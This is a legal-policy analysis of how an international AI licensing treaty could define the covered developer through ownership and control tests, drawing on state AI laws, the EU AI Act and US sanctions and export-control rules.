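# Ownership and Control Tests for Defining an AI Developer in a Treaty

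## What a definition of an AI developer has to settle

An ownership or control test is a legal rule for deciding when several companies, or a company and the people who own or control it, count as one. Tax authorities, competition regulators, bank supervisors and sanctions offices use such tests because anyone can cheaply form a new company and move business into it. A treaty that required AI developers to hold a licence before training certain models would face the same problem. It would have to define the covered developer, the person or group that needs the licence. If the definition were too loose, a firm could keep training those models without a licence through a company that the licence does not mention.

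The only binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and contains no duty aimed at general-purpose models, the kind that the large developers train. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that at the UN General Assembly of September 2026, Türkiye called for a UN convention, Singapore called for a framework convention, and both Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting.

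### How a company is put together

In law, a person can be a human being (a natural person) or an entity, usually a company, that can own property and sign contracts in its own name (a legal person). Because a company has separate legal personality, its debts, contracts and licences belong to it and not to its owners. Suppose a company called Tarn holds a licence to train a model. Tarn's founder does not hold that licence, and neither does a second company that the founder owns. If the second company breaks the rules, Tarn has not broken them unless another rule links the two companies.

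Shareholders own a company. Those with voting shares elect a board of directors, and the board runs the business. A shareholder can itself be a company. If it controls the company whose shares it owns, it is the parent and the other company is its subsidiary. A parent may have its own parent, and the one that no other company controls is the ultimate parent. All the companies under one controller form a corporate group. An affiliate of a company is any person that controls it, that it controls, or that shares a controller with it. California's AI statute, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, uses the word the same way.

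A shell company does little or no business of its own and exists to hold assets or sign contracts for someone else. This is often lawful, but unlawful uses are common too. *Unmasking Control* (Berkhout and Fernando, 2022), an International Monetary Fund guide, cites a study of 150 cases of grand corruption that found companies had been misused in 128.

Nominees and trusts also separate the name on the register from the person in charge. A nominee holds shares or a directorship in their own name but acts on someone else's instructions, so anyone who looks up the company finds the nominee. A trust splits ownership between a trustee, who holds the legal title, and beneficiaries, who receive the benefit. The person who set up the trust may keep some say over who gets what. Berkhout and Fernando point out that many trusts don't have to be registered, and the authorities of the country whose law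 governs a trust may not know that it exists.

A person's share of a company's ownership can easily differ from their share of its votes and their control over its decisions. In a company with 100 shares, the founder might keep 10 shares with ten votes each, while outside investors hold the other 90 with one vote each. The founder would then own 10 percent of the company but have 100 of its 190 votes, or 53 percent. Berkhout and Fernando warn that unequal voting rights can reduce the stake needed for control below any of the percentages that countries commonly use to define ownership, which they give as 25, 20 or 10 percent.

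People who own no shares in a company can also control its decisions. A lender, for example, may write terms into a loan that let it direct the borrower's affairs. This is contractual control, which comes from agreements rather than shares. Effective control is broader, and means the power to decide what a company does, regardless of how much of it one owns. Negative control is weaker. If a company needs the consent of an investor with a 15 percent stake for its annual budget, that investor can stop the company from spending but cannot make it train a model.

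### States sign, companies hold the licence

Treaties bind states. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) explains that states bear the formal duties in human rights law, including making sure that private actors within their control respect the rights. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the obligations in the Council of Europe convention as principles that the parties put into effect through domestic law, with a choice left to them over the private sector. A licensing agreement would probably work the same way. Each state would promise that nobody under its jurisdiction trains a covered model without a licence, pass a law to that effect, and issue the licences through its own regulator.

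A treaty's definition of an AI developer has to work in many systems of company law. Berkhout and Fernando caution that a type of company can differ a good deal between two countries even if both use the same name for it. In some countries a partnership has no legal existence apart from its partners. A foundation has a board and a stated purpose instead of owners. An *Anstalt*, a form found mostly in civil-law countries, has no members or shareholders, and its founder keeps control of it. If an *Anstalt* trained a model, a treaty clause based on shares would not identify who controlled the *Anstalt*, but a clause based on who can appoint and remove the people in charge would.

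Countries also differ in the records regulators could start from. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, found no registration system specific to AI in the United States, only ordinary business registration for the companies producing the models. She notes that China already registers algorithms and chatbots.

A treaty could try to avoid defining an AI developer by regulating the activity instead of the actor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic in a run), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and keep any cluster of more than 16 high-end AI chips in monitored facilities. A run above the 10^24 limit would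 be unlawful whoever performed it, so a firm could not avoid the ban by using a subsidiary.

A licensing agreement has to identify who receives a licence and who loses it after a breach, even if the size of a model triggers the duty to hold one. The dispute about what should trigger regulation therefore matters less for such an agreement. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, prefers thresholds based on computing power, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue the reverse. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a Californian bill of that year. They add that some dangers, such as poor vetting of staff or the theft of an algorithmic secret, come from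 the firm rather than from any particular model.

### Three questions

Suppose that Tarn Holdings, a company registered in one state, owns two other companies. Tarn Research employs the scientists in a second state, and Tarn Compute rents the chips in a third. A woman living in a fourth state controls most of the votes in Tarn Holdings through a trust.

A definition has to settle which legal persons count as one developer. The answer is a list of companies, here perhaps all three. That list determines whose spending or computing power a regulator adds together, a step called aggregation, before comparing the total with a threshold. It also determines whose breaches put the licence at risk.

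A definition has to settle which natural persons own or control the developer. Berkhout and Fernando insist that the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, is always a human being, so an inquiry that ends at Tarn Holdings is unfinished. A regulator needs the names to vet people, penalise them, and notice when someone who lost one licence applies for another under a new company name.

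A definition has to settle which state sponsors the developer, meaning which state vouches for it under the treaty and must supervise it. Each of the four states in the example has some claim to that role, and each has a reason to hope that another will take on the work. A state can have power over a company without sponsoring it. Under Hadfield's proposal, commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered before using it, so a country could exert power over foreign developers through access to its market.

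A test that answers one question well may be useless for another. In the Tarn case, a rule that treats a parent and its majority-owned subsidiaries as one developer identifies the companies but not the woman behind the trust. The answer to one question can also depend on the answer to another. If she owned Tarn Research and Tarn Compute directly, with no holding company above them, they would have no common parent, and a regulator could treat them as one developer only after finding out about her.

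### Ways round a definition

Firms under pressure reorganise. The examples below are invented, with Wick as a second company.

- Training in an unlicensed subsidiary. Tarn's licence caps the size of the models it may train. A wholly owned subsidiary that the licence does not name rents the chips and trains a larger one.
- Splitting work to stay under a threshold. The agreement covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and Tarn spends $1.2 billion. It divides the budget among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each.
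- Using a nominee shareholder. A regulator has barred Tarn's founder from owning another developer. Her lawyer buys Wick in his own name and votes the shares as she tells him.
- Controlling by contract. Tarn owns no part of Wick. A services agreement lets Tarn choose Wick's chief executive and gives it every model that Wick trains.
- Holding a stake just under the line. The agreement treats a holder of 25 percent as an affiliate, and Tarn buys 24.9 percent of Wick. Thousands of small investors who seldom vote own the rest.
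- Moving staff and model weights to a new company. Inspectors open a case against Tarn. Within a month its senior researchers and a copy of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are at a start-up with different shareholders.

Export controls face a similar difficulty, and companies restricted by them have reportedly set up new subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that the Israeli spyware vendor QuaDream set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach the European market once export controls restricted its access. Kharon, a company that screens firms for trade restrictions, describes Chinese technology companies that launched new subsidiaries after the US Commerce Department put them on its Entity List of restricted firms. One of its two case studies is Shanghai Biren Technology, which the Department had listed together with more than half a dozen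 of its existing subsidiaries. Kharon has a commercial interest in the problem, but the Atlantic Council reports the same pattern. Neither case involves an AI licence.

Ball and Ramakrishnan address budget splitting because their own sample clause has a $1 billion spending trigger. They argue that other fields of law already have doctrines against such manoeuvres, and that these should work better here because so few companies are at the frontier (they count five to ten in the United States) that bad-faith evasion would be particularly obvious. That is persuasive for a well-known firm that divides its own budget, but less so for a nominee meant to escape notice or a start-up abroad that nobody is watching yet. Even a regulator who notices the manoeuvre needs a rule that makes it a breach.

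The six routes fail or succeed for different reasons. Subsidiaries and split budgets don't hide who owns what, so a clause that counts a whole corporate group as one developer deals with both. A nominee may escape even a well-written clause because the evidence of ownership is missing. Contracts and 24.9 percent stakes can keep a company outside a definition based only on shareholdings, even when every document is available. The transfer of staff and weights is the hardest to address because the companies involved need not keep any ownership or contractual tie, so a regulator would have to track the people and the files.

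Openly joint projects raise a milder version of the problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats several legal entities "in formal partnership" as a single developer, expressly to close loopholes of this sort. The word "formal" would exclude two companies that act in concert on an understanding but sign nothing.

### The opposite error

A definition that covers "any person with influence over a developer" could combine rival companies into one developer. Suppose a pension fund holds 3 percent of each of four rival laboratories and has never tried to steer any of them. If a shared shareholder is enough to link companies, the four count as one developer. A broad reading of contractual control would also combine them with a chip maker or cloud provider that sells to all of them on terms that restrict how they use the equipment. Where a government owns many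 companies, or has legal power to give orders to any of them, every laboratory in the country could become part of a single covered developer, along with unrelated state companies such as the railway. Berkhout and Fernando observe that countries do not agree on how much state ownership or control makes a company state-owned.

An overbroad definition would make companies answer for each other's breaches even when they cannot see each other's books. If the agreement allotted computing power per developer, rivals would have to share one allowance. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that when triggers cover too many firms, regulators with few technical staff spend their time on companies that pose no special risk, and the burden of compliance discourages start-ups. An overbroad definition would also be hard to defend politically, because companies would have good grounds to complain about it.

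### Four criteria for judging a test

LawAI describes a good threshold as a "clear, measurable, and verifiable bar" that correlates with the risk a policy is meant to address. Those qualities are most of what a test of ownership or control needs.

Coverage is how closely the people the test includes match the people who can in fact direct the training of a covered model. A test has worse coverage if it misses a hidden controller or includes a passive pension fund.

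Certainty means that a company's lawyer can work out in advance whether the company counts as a developer, and that two regulators looking at the same facts reach the same answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect American states to have trouble with consistency, because similar wording on computing power could cover a model in one state but not in its neighbour. Inconsistency between the parties to a treaty would matter more, because a firm could settle in whichever country interpreted the clause most leniently.

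The work needed to prove ownership or control depends on what has to be shown and who has to show it. A share register is enough to prove a percentage. Proving that a lender runs a company may require internal emails, and Berkhout and Fernando describe how investigations slow down when a chain of ownership crosses several countries. Outsiders may also have to do some of the work. Kharon notes that a rule extending export restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries would leave private industry to do the ownership screening. Tests that are easy to prove tend to have weak coverage, since the facts that are easiest to look up are also the easiest for companies to arrange in their favor.

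The last criterion, which LawAI's phrase omits, is resistance to restructuring. The Atlantic Council criticises export controls because restrictions on named entities are static while corporate structures change. A test resists restructuring if its result stays the same when a firm reorganises without changing who makes the decisions. One way to measure this is to ask what the firm would have to give up to escape the test. A holder of 25 percent can escape a 25 percent rule by selling a small fraction of its shares, but it can escape a rule about who chooses the chief executive only by giving up that choice.

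## How AI laws and draft agreements define the developer now

Lawmakers writing the first rules for advanced AI put most of their effort into defining "model". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares five definitions from three measures: President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the European Union's AI Act. All five describe a kind of model, using some mix of computing power, cost and capability. The measures then placed duties on whoever developed such a model.

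Three American states have since passed laws that also define the developer. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

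All three laws make developers publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but none is a licensing law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing the same core template, and anyone drafting a treaty clause would be tempted to start from it.

### California: whose revenue, whose computing power

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer and places heavier duties on the upper one. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one whose annual gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

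The law uses "affiliate" in the usual sense and counts control exercised through intermediaries. Suppose Tarn Research trains the model and has no revenue, while its parent, Tarn Holdings, earns $400 million selling software and its sister company, Tarn Compute, earns $150 million renting out chips. Their combined revenue of $550 million puts Tarn Research in the large tier, so Tarn can't avoid that tier by putting its scientists in a company without customers.

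If Tarn Compute's only customer is Tarn Research, its $150 million in revenue came from within the group. An accountant preparing consolidated accounts would exclude it, leaving $400 million, which is below the threshold. The definition refers to revenues that the companies "collectively" had and does not specify whether to exclude payments between them.

A bigger gap is that the definitions don't include "control", or "person" either, so a court would have to look for both meanings elsewhere in Californian law. This matters mainly for a laboratory with little revenue and a rich backer, since a developer that earns billions passes $500 million without help from any affiliate. Suppose Wick has trained a model above 10^26 operations and sold nothing yet, and Tarn holds 30 percent of its shares and picks two of its five directors. If that amounts to control, Wick is a large frontier developer.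 If it doesn't, Wick stays in the lower tier, even if its investors have given it several billion dollars.

The law's computing power test does not mention affiliates. To be a frontier developer, a person must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. On a literal reading, two sister companies that each did part of the training could therefore both fall outside the law.

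SB 53 counts the computing power from a model's original training run together with that from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Without the requirement that a developer itself use the computing power, a small company that lightly adjusted somebody else's enormous model might become a frontier developer. The drafters could have protected that small company and still counted the sister company's computing power by repeating the words "together with its affiliates" from the revenue test.

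It can also be hard to tell which company "has trained" a model. Tarn Research's scientists write the code, Tarn Compute's chips run it, and the board of Tarn Holdings orders and pays for the run, which might count as initiating the training.

Counting an affiliate's revenue doesn't make the affiliate a developer. Tarn Holdings' revenue puts Tarn Research in the large tier, but the duties still rest on whoever trained the model. A licensing agreement that borrowed these definitions would specify whose revenue to add up, but not whether a breach by Tarn Compute puts Tarn Research's licence at risk.

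### New York and Illinois: a group as one person

New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer by computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The amendment also cut the maximum civil penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

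The change made affiliates far more important. A company like Wick uses a great deal of computing power before it has any customers, so the old threshold would have covered it directly. Under the new threshold, Wick reaches the top tier only if someone with revenue controls it. In the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the clause on civil penalties applies only to large frontier developers. Lower-tier developers must still report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but that clause sets no penalty if they fail to. Whether the attorney general can fine Wick at all could therefore depend on whether Tarn controls it, and neither New York's definitions nor California's explain "control".

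New York defines "person" with a list that includes individuals, partnerships and corporations and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text as one chamber passed it) ends its list the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine found that the enacted Illinois law closely follows the other two states' definitions.

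The final words, on groups acting in concert, may matter more than the whole definition of affiliate. If Tarn Research and Tarn Compute train a model together, they are arguably a group acting in concert, which makes them one person and so one frontier developer. Their computing power would then be counted together, and both would owe the duties. The same reasoning could apply to Tarn and Wick if they ran a joint project, even if neither owned a share in the other. But neither text specifies what acting in concert requires. A regulator might demand a written agreement, or might infer a common plan from the companies' behaviour. A broad reading could even cover a cloud provider that adapts its data centre to one customer's training run, because the two are cooperating closely.

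Because the definition includes individuals, the woman who controls Tarn Holdings through a trust is an affiliate of Tarn Research, and so is any other business she controls. The revenue of her hotel chain would therefore count as well. Tarn Research and Tarn Compute would remain affiliates even without the holding company.

The word "nongovernmental" would work poorly in a treaty. A licensing agreement among states would have to cover models that governments train for themselves, but a government laboratory doesn't appear to be a person under either definition. New York also exempts both a public research consortium called Empire AI and accredited universities in the state, the latter to the extent that they are doing academic research.

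Small differences in wording can change who falls within the law. The New York list includes a "business trust", while the engrossed Illinois bill has "business, trust", with a comma that may be a slip but brings in trusts of every kind. The Illinois definition of a frontier developer is also shorter than the other two. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without requiring that the person itself used all of that computing power. A company that finished a model its sister company had begun, or a small company that adjusts somebody else's model, would therefore find it harder to argue that it was outside the Illinois law.

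Illinois adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the main difference from the other two laws. The audit clause has its own ownership test, which bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The clause sets no minimum percentage, so a single share seems enough to disqualify the auditor. But it mentions only the developer and the auditor, so if Tarn Holdings owned the auditor, Tarn Research could point out that it held no interest itself. Applying the bill's existing definition of affiliate to the clause would have closed this gap.

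### New York's ownership filing

One provision of the RAISE Act comes closer to a licence than anything else in the three laws. From January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The codified section, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, makes the developer identify its owners:

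- If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more, and everyone who did so in the preceding five years.
- If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list those who own 50 percent or more.

The five-year history is well designed because it still lists an owner who sells to a friend a month before the filing. It also covers former owners of the developer's predecessors. The developer must file again every two years, after a material change, or whenever ownership of the model changes hands. The last trigger partly addresses the case where a firm under investigation moves its model to a new company.

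The 50 percent threshold for public companies is much weaker. If "interest" means a share of the ownership, a founder who owns 10 percent of a listed company's shares but casts 53 percent of the votes would not appear, and the company may have nobody to list. A private laboratory with a listed parent seems to fall under both rules, and an investor who holds 6 percent through the parent would appear under one and not the other. The act's definitions don't cover beneficial ownership. The section also asks for "persons or entities", so a company can list an investment fund without naming any of the people behind it.

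A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any other liability. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for the top tier. The office collects the ownership information that a licensing authority would need, but the section gives it no power to reject a filing because of who the owners are.

### The European Union: whose name is on the model

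The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as the entity that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The definition does not depend on ownership. If Tarn Research trains a model and Tarn Holdings sells it as Tarn's, Tarn Holdings is the provider because it had the model developed, even if the two companies have no shareholder in common. A firm therefore cannot avoid being the provider by hiring a contractor to train its model, and a regulator doesn't have to prove that one company controls the other.

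The drawback for a licensing agreement is that the duties depend on a model being placed on the market. The Commission reads "placing on the market" to include some internal use, where a model is essential to a service the company sells or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company trains and keeps for its own research could still fall outside the duties. The agreement imagined here would require a licence before training begins, when there may be no product or brand.

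The Commission published guidelines on these terms in July 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* reports that a consortium's coordinator typically counts as the provider, though the consortium itself may instead. That gives joint projects one responsible party, but the members can influence who it is by choosing their coordinator. There is less guidance on corporate groups. The FAQ lists collaborative development and work by third parties among the scenarios in the guidelines, but doesn't mention parents or subsidiaries. The guidelines are also not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority, and the Commission expects to judge each case on its facts.

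A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25 operations. This threshold protects small modifiers, whereas California relies on personal use to protect them. As with any fixed threshold, a group of companies could stay below it by dividing the work, and here too the FAQ has no rule for adding up the compute that related companies used.

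The EU act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities matching the most advanced models, but the provider can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having such capabilities. The EU rules apply this approach only to models, but a treaty could use it to test for control, with a fixed threshold for most cases and some discretion for the rest.

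### Counting what a firm spends

Ball and Ramakrishnan would stop using the model as the starting point, partly because computing power is getting harder to count. Someone must decide whether computation used to generate training data with one model counts toward the total of the model trained on that data, and whether to count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. If models keep learning after release, running them might also count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that all these questions have answers, but expect the answers to be intricate.

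Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because a drug doesn't change after it ships. They supervise many banks and insurers as institutions, because the products change constantly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a sound product dangerous. Regulating the firm would also avoid disputes over when an updated model becomes a new one, since a developer could report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running.

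Their sample clause defines a covered frontier developer as "an individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. For a licensing scheme, this has an advantage over a revenue test because it would cover a start-up with $3 billion from investors and no customers as soon as the start-up planned to spend that much. California's top tier would exclude the same start-up unless an affiliate had enough revenue.

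The clause does not mention affiliates, so an "entity" could be any single company in a group. Ball and Ramakrishnan write elsewhere in the paper of "closely related groups of entities", and in their conclusion of "related entities acting in concert", but the clause uses neither phrase. They call its wording illustrative. To prevent budget splitting, they rely on doctrines such as the common control tests in banking law, which belong to particular national legal systems. A court in a country without these doctrines would have only the words of the treaty.

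The omission matters more for their proposal than it would for a rule about models. They describe corporate entities as a far older and more stable structure than AI models. That is true of the handful of firms at the frontier, whose names change slowly, but much less true of the legal entities inside each firm, which a lawyer can create in days. A sloppy definition of the company leaves some doubt about who owes the duties under a rule that regulates models, but it can leave nobody covered under a rule that regulates companies.

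Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a different weakness, that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well below any spending threshold. They also describe a compromise in which one sufficiently large model brings the developer's whole operation under regulation. SB 53 already works partly this way.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows events to June 2026, found no binding US federal law on frontier developers. An executive order that June set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. Several developers also had testing agreements with a federal centre. An agreement that a company signs in its own name doesn't need to define a developer, though it may not bind the company's affiliates.

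In August 2026 Congress was weighing a number of bills, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by ARI, an advocacy group. ARI's own blueprint would cover a developer that has trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on "aggregate training of AI ...". "Aggregate" here refers to the total across one developer's training runs. The scope provision doesn't add together the spending of related companies, so the blueprint does less to stop a developer from avoiding coverage by splitting its spending among them than the state laws that ARI wants Congress to improve on.

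### International texts

The Council of Europe's convention lets each party choose how to deal with the private sector. Two parties could therefore regulate the same corporate group under different definitions, or one could regulate it and the other not, without either breaking the convention. That may be tolerable for a treaty of general principles, but much less so for a licensing agreement.

By contrast, a draft treaty on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an article defining sixteen terms, most of them about hardware and training. The article does not define developer, person, affiliate or control.

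The central term is the covered chip cluster, meaning a set of chips that are in the same place, share a fast connection, or work together over a network, with a combined computing capacity greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100s. One of the draft's examples is three servers in one building with eight H100s each. If each of Tarn's three companies owned one of those servers, the building would still contain a covered cluster, because the definition adds up chips by location and connection, regardless of who owns them.

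Because the draft ignores ownership, Tarn could own 100 buildings with 16 chips in each and have no covered cluster, as long as it kept the connections slow and the workloads separate. A rule based on ownership would count all 1,600 chips. The draft's approach is reasonable if the danger lies in one large training run, since chips that cannot work together cannot easily perform one. But it doesn't show a regulator when a single buyer is accumulating chips. US export rules on chips look at a buyer's ultimate parent partly for this reason.

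The draft also tells the parties to assume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the treaty's limits without explicit authorisation from the treaty's supervisory body. An authorisation has to name somebody. If the body authorised Tarn Research, the definitions wouldn't settle whether Tarn Compute could rely on that permission, or whether the body could withdraw it over something Tarn Holdings had done.

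Of the texts in the table, only the three state laws use control to link companies, and their definitions leave the word itself unexplained.

| Text | Regulated person | Affiliates included? | Control defined? | What the text adds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Person who trains a model above 10^26 operations | For revenue only | No | Revenue of the developer and its affiliates |
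| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same, and a group acting in concert can be one person | For revenue | No | Revenue as in California; arguably computing power within a group acting in concert |
| Illinois, SB 315 (engrossed) | Same as New York, with a looser link between the person and the computing power | For revenue | No | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act | Provider that markets a model under its own name | No; a consortium's coordinator usually answers for it | No control test | Computing power spent on one model |
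| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Individual or entity spending over $1 billion a year | No | No control test | One entity's annual research spending |
| ARI's blueprint | Developer above 10^26 operations and $100 million a year | Not in the scope provision | No control test in the scope provision | One developer's training spending over a year |
| Council of Europe convention | States | Left to domestic law | Left to domestic law | Left to domestic law |
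| If Anyone Builds It draft treaty | No developer defined; the limits attach to training runs and chip clusters | No | No control test in the definitions | Chips in one place or on one network |

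## Ownership percentage rules

The simplest way to give "control" a fixed meaning is to set an ownership threshold, the percentage of a company's shares that a group must hold for the company to count as part of the group. Lawyers call this a bright-line rule because the result depends on one fact and nobody has to judge who really runs the company. American sanctions and export controls provide two examples, both meant to stop a restricted company from trading through companies it owns.

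### The 50 Percent Rule and the Affiliates Rule

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of sanctioned people and companies. Americans generally may not deal with anyone on the list and must freeze ("block") any listed party's property they hold. The 50 Percent Rule in OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014) extends the block to any entity at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by blocked persons, even if the entity is on no list. A bank that discovers that a sanctioned man owns 60 percent of a shipping company must treat the company as sanctioned too, without waiting for an OFAC decision.

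The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Entity List, which names parties that need special permission to receive many American goods and technologies. Until September 2025, a listing covered the named company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. The Bureau explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it had to keep publishing rules to add such subsidiaries one by one. To address this, it issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applied the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies held at least 50 percent.

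An AI agreement could borrow this directly. If Tarn Holdings' licence caps the size of its models, a 50 percent rule would apply the cap to a wholly owned subsidiary from the day Tarn forms it, even if the regulator doesn't know the subsidiary exists. But both American rules apply only downwards, from an owner to the companies it owns. If the regulator had licensed Tarn Research instead, the cap would cover Tarn Research's subsidiaries but not its sister company, Tarn Compute. A clause of this type therefore has to start from the ultimate parent.

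The Affiliates Rule also leaves out American companies, even where a listed party owns most of the shares, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes. That makes some sense for an export rule, but a treaty that copied it would let a developer train without a licence through a subsidiary in its home state.

### Tracing a chain

Suppose A owns 60 percent of B, and B owns 50 percent of C. There are two ways to work out A's position in C.

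Suppose A owns 60 percent of B, and B owns 50 percent of C. A rule with a 50 percent threshold can measure A's indirect stake in C in two ways. The first is to multiply the stakes, which gives A 30 percent of C, so the rule doesn't cover C. The second is to apply the threshold at each tier. A owns at least half of B, so the rule covers B and counts all of B's 50 percent stake in C, which means it covers C too. The US Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses the second method. In its example, a blocked person owns 50 percent of one entity, which owns 50 percent of another, and the second entity is blocked even though multiplication would give only 25 percent.

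If A owns 60 percent of B and B owns half of C, multiplying the percentages measures A's share of C's profits. Tracing ownership tier by tier comes closer to measuring A's power, because a 60 percent owner can usually tell B how to vote, and B casts half the votes in C. Tracing is more useful for a licensing agreement, where the question is who can order a training run.

The weakness of tier-by-tier tracing is that if A's stake in B drops to 49.9 percent, the rule no longer covers B or C, even if B owns all of C. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that the rule disregards stakes held through a company like B and attributes no proportional share to the sanctioned minority owner.

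The table compares the two methods, with a 50 percent threshold throughout.

| Structure | A's share of the last company, by multiplication | Caught by multiplication? | Caught tier by tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 60% of B; B owns 50% of C | 30% | No | Yes |
| A owns 49.9% of B; B owns 100% of C | 49.9% | No | No |
| A owns 50% of B; B owns 50% of C; C owns 50% of D | 12.5% | No | Yes |
| A owns 49.9% of C directly, and 49.9% of B, which owns the other 50.1% of C | 74.9% | Yes | No |

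The chain in the third row could be any length. If ten companies, starting with A, each held half of the next, A would be entitled to about 0.1 percent of the last company's profits, and the rule would still apply.

In the fourth row, A takes three quarters of C's profits, but the tier-by-tier rule leaves A out. Whether that is a mistake depends on who owns the other 50.1 percent of B. If thousands of small investors do, A probably runs both companies, and the rule should have included it. If a single rival does, that rival runs B, and through B it runs C, while taking only about 25 percent of C's profits, so the rule is right to leave A out. A's percentages are the same in both cases, so a treaty that used multiplication as a second trigger to catch the first case would also wrongly catch the second.

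### Adding up several owners

Both American rules also add together the stakes of different restricted owners. If two listed companies hold 30 percent and 20 percent of a third, the total is 50 percent and the restrictions apply. They would stop applying if one of the two sold a tenth of a percentage point, which would bring the total to 49.9 percent. The owners don't need to act together or even know about each other. OFAC introduced this kind of aggregation with its 2014 guidance.

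Sanctions rules can add up separate owners' stakes because they count only people already on a list of those the government wants to restrict. An agreement that licenses developers has no such list for deciding which companies form one developer, and the stakes of all the shareholders in any company add up to 100 percent. The agreement would have to limit the sum to owners in the same corporate group or owners acting in concert. Simple aggregation would suit the narrower purpose of keeping out people who have lost a licence. If the regulator had barred two former founders from the industry and they held 30 and 20 percent of Wick, it could refuse Wick a licence without having to prove that they were acting together.

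When a company's owners are under different restrictions, the Bureau applies the strictest ones to the company. In its worked example, Company A needs a licence for every item the export rules cover, and the Bureau presumes that it will refuse. Company B needs a licence only for items on a shorter list, and the Bureau decides case by case. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent, so C must follow A's terms. The same would be true if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35 percent. If C owned half of Company D, D would have to follow A's terms too. If one listed owner qualifies for an exception from the licence requirement and another does not, their joint company cannot use the exception.

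The principle would work well for joint projects between AI developers. If Tarn's licence capped its training runs at 10^25 operations and Wick's at 10^26, a company they owned equally would have to stay under 10^25. Otherwise Tarn could avoid its cap by finding a partner with a higher one.

If Tarn and Wick each own half of a joint company, it belongs to both under a threshold of "50 percent or more" and to neither under a threshold of "more than 50 percent". Under the "50 percent or more" threshold, a clause that treated every company linked through affiliates as one developer would also merge the two rivals. The better course is to count the joint company as part of both groups for caps and breaches, and to provide that joint ownership of a company does not by itself make its owners affiliates of each other.

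### A rule traded away

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and lasted six weeks, during which a temporary general licence allowed certain transactions with affiliates to continue. On 1 November, the White House announced a one-year suspension as part of a wider trade agreement with China (National Law Review, 2026). The suspension notice removed the rule's changes effective 10 November 2025 and scheduled them to return automatically a year later (Federal Register, 2025).

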